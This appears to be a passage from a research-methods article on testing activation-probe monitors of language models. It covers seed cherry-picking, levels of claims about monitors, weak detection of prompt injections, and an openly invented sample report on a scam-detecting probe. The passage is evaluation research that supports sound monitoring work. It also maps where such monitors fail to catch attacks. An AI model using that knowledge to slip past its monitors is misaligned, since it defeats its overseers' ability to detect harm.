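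Bates and colleagues propose a nested form of cross-validation that estimates the variance better. *Is K-fold cross validation the best model selection method for Machine Learning?* (2024) confirms that this method is more reliable, but finds that its intervals vary a lot and are too wide in small samples. *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error* (Bayle, Janson and colleagues, 2020) shows that simpler intervals are valid for large samples if small changes in the training data barely affect the classifier. A probe with thousands of coordinates and few training examples may not meet that condition.

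A separate test set avoids the overlap between folds. The developer can resample the test prompts many times and see how much the result changes, as Tsatsos did with 2,474 prompts. If several rows come from one task, the developer should resample whole tasks rather than single rows. The resulting interval is calculated with the probe held fixed, so it leaves out the uncertainty due to the calibration data. Repeated draws of the calibration data can show that uncertainty. Leave-one-dataset-out folds also overlap, and the datasets are not a random sample of future traffic, so the individual results are more informative than an interval around their mean.

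### How a single seed can flatter a detector

Many programs use a number called a seed to fix their random choices, and published code usually includes one. Tehabsim and colleagues ran MTK with about 50 seeds for each of four models. The published seed gave the second-highest mean AUROC for Llama-2 and the highest for Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna. If the developers had picked seeds without seeing any results, the chance of ranking this high on all four models would be about one in three million. The developers may have tuned the seeds on some of their data, but Tehabsim and colleagues do not speculate about the developers' reasons. MTK's seed also determines which attack prompts the test includes, so a favourable seed could produce an easier test as well as a better detector.

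Reporting the best of several seeds raises a probe's score more when results vary more between seeds. If the results are normally distributed, the best of ten is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 50 is 2.2 above it. With a standard deviation of 0.01 in AUROC, reporting the best of 50 adds about 0.02.

Logistic regression on fixed data usually gives the same probe whatever the seed, so the seed affects a linear probe mainly by changing which examples are selected. In Roth's experiments, choosing the best of 100 seeds added nothing for logistic regression but added 0.026 for random forests, which make random choices during training.

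Developers can legitimately try many seeds if they choose among them without using the test data. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their probe types with 100 seeds and kept the seed with the lowest validation error. Compared with keeping the seed with the median validation error, this lowered their weighted error rate on the test data by 0.008 on average. Switching from their linear probe to the best architecture lowered it by 0.039.

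### What a result allows a developer to claim

Gao ranks the claims a developer might make about a monitor in levels, each of which needs more evidence than the one below. The right-hand column shows the highest level that Gao's four test settings reached.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Highest level for |
|---|---|---|
| The activations contain readable information | a probe fixed in advance ranks new cases well | injected agents, failing web agents |
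| The probe adds predictive value | it improves on a strong monitor that sees the same text at the same moment, by more than sampling error | high-stakes inputs, refusals |
| The alarm policy is valid | a threshold fixed on independent data keeps the FPR within budget and catches enough, with enough test cases to tell | none |

Adding activations to a text-only monitor substantially improved its detection of high-stakes inputs. At the 5% threshold, the combined monitor caught 64% of them and the text-only monitor caught 38%, both below the 80% that Gao had required for an alarm policy. Adding activations did not improve detection of prompt injections. At the same threshold, the combined monitor caught one attack case and the text-only monitor caught two.

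The ladder also makes modest claims easier to state. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) cross-validates classifiers within its test datasets and describes the resulting AUROC as an upper bound on separability, not as the performance of a deployed monitor. In Gao's terms, this is a claim about readable information. Even a valid alarm policy would not show that acting on the alarms helps, which Gao treats as a separate question that requires an experiment on the intervention itself.

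### A sample report

Suppose a developer has built a difference-of-means probe that flags requests for help with scams. It reads the layer 16 activations of an 8-billion-parameter chat model at the last token of the user's message. The developer wants to be 95% confident that the probe's false positive rate (FPR) is at most 1%. All details and figures in this example are invented.

| Calibration set | Source | Size | Labelling | Selection rule |
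|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | chatbot traffic, March | 2,000 benign prompts | moderation software, with a reviewer checking 200 | random, one prompt per user |
| Direction | three sources: fraud investigators, a public benchmark, a language model | 300 contrast pairs, 100 per source | two reviewers working separately | random among pairs on which both agreed, matched for length and topic |
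| Threshold | chatbot traffic, April | 1,000 benign prompts | moderation software, with a reviewer reading the top scores and removing two scam requests | random, one prompt per user; threshold at the fifth-highest score |

The developer chose the layer by leaving out one source of the direction set at a time. For each leave-one-source-out result, the developer chose the layer again without the omitted source. The AUROCs were 0.95, 0.91 and 0.78, and the lowest was on the investigators' prompts.

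The final test used new prompts from other sources. The text-only baseline had the same training data, and its threshold came from the same 1,000 benign prompts.

| Test prompts | Flagged by the probe | 95% interval | Range over 20 redrawn calibration sets | Flagged by text-only baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot traffic, May, benign | 21 of 3,000 (0.7%) | 0.4–1.1% | 0.4–1.3% | 0.8% |
| Benign questions about scams | 36 of 400 (9%) | 6–12% | 6–15% | 14% |
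| Fake bank emails | 148 of 200 (74%) | 67–80% | 69–78% | 55% |
| Romance scams | 61 of 120 (51%) | 42–60% | 35–58% | 38% |
| Scripts for scam calls | 2 of 15 (13%) | 2–40% | 0–33% | 20% |

These results support the claim that the probe adds predictive value for bank emails, and probably for romance scams. The FPR on May traffic is consistent with the 1% target, although the upper end of its interval is slightly higher. The developer can't claim that the probe detects scam calls, because it caught only two of the 15 scripts and the baseline caught three. An operator would also learn that about one in eleven people with an innocent question about scams would trigger an alarm.

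### Private traffic and rare harms

Testing on real traffic requires access to private conversations, and someone has to read some of them to check the labels. Kramár and colleagues could use Google's traffic after removing personal data. Outside researchers usually depend on public collections such as ToxicChat and WildChat, which Tehabsim and colleagues describe as useful but incomplete substitutes. An operator that cannot publish its prompts can still publish the counts, or each prompt's score and label with an anonymous code for its task or user. Gao's published material similarly lets others recompute the reported figures from saved scores, but not rerun the whole experiment.

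Detection of rare harms is harder to measure because there are few positive examples. When a probe catches none of 38 attacks, its true TPR could still be as high as 9%. Gao had required at least 40 positive cases before running the test, so the AgentDojo result officially has too few. Estimating a TPR near 50% to within ten percentage points takes about 100 unsafe examples, and getting within five points takes nearly 400. Dividing 100 examples among ten categories leaves ten in each, so each category's estimate is uncertain by about 30 points either way. Tyagi and Heimersheim showed that a handful of positives can be enough to train a probe, but measuring its detection rate takes more. For very rare harms, a developer may have to report the raw counts and make no claim about the TPR.

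Leave-one-dataset-out testing takes little compute for linear probes. The developer computes the activations once, then fits one probe per held-out dataset, and Fomin reports that each fit takes minutes.

### Which recommendations rest on experiments?

Direct experiments on probes and similar detectors support holding out whole datasets, checking the FPR on real traffic, testing difficult benign prompts and reporting the TPR by category. In each case, researchers measured a failure that a simpler test would have missed. The evidence for redrawing calibration data comes mainly from MTK, and linear probes may be less sensitive to which examples are drawn. Roth's figures on selection bias come from tabular datasets with a median of 18 features, so the size of the effect could differ for activations.

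Other parts of the protocol are matters of judgement, including whether 1% is the right false-alarm budget, how many redraws are enough and which datasets are similar enough to leave out together. Gao describes the 80% detection requirement as a rule for that project. When Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds, they weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. An operator guarding against a rarer but more serious harm might choose a different weighting.

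Fomin, Gao, and Tehabsim and colleagues all used fixed datasets or recorded tasks. Their results show that weaker tests overstate performance, but they don't show that probes that pass the full protocol work better in deployment. To test that, an operator would have to publish predicted false-alarm and detection rates before deploying a probe, then compare them with the rates measured in deployment.
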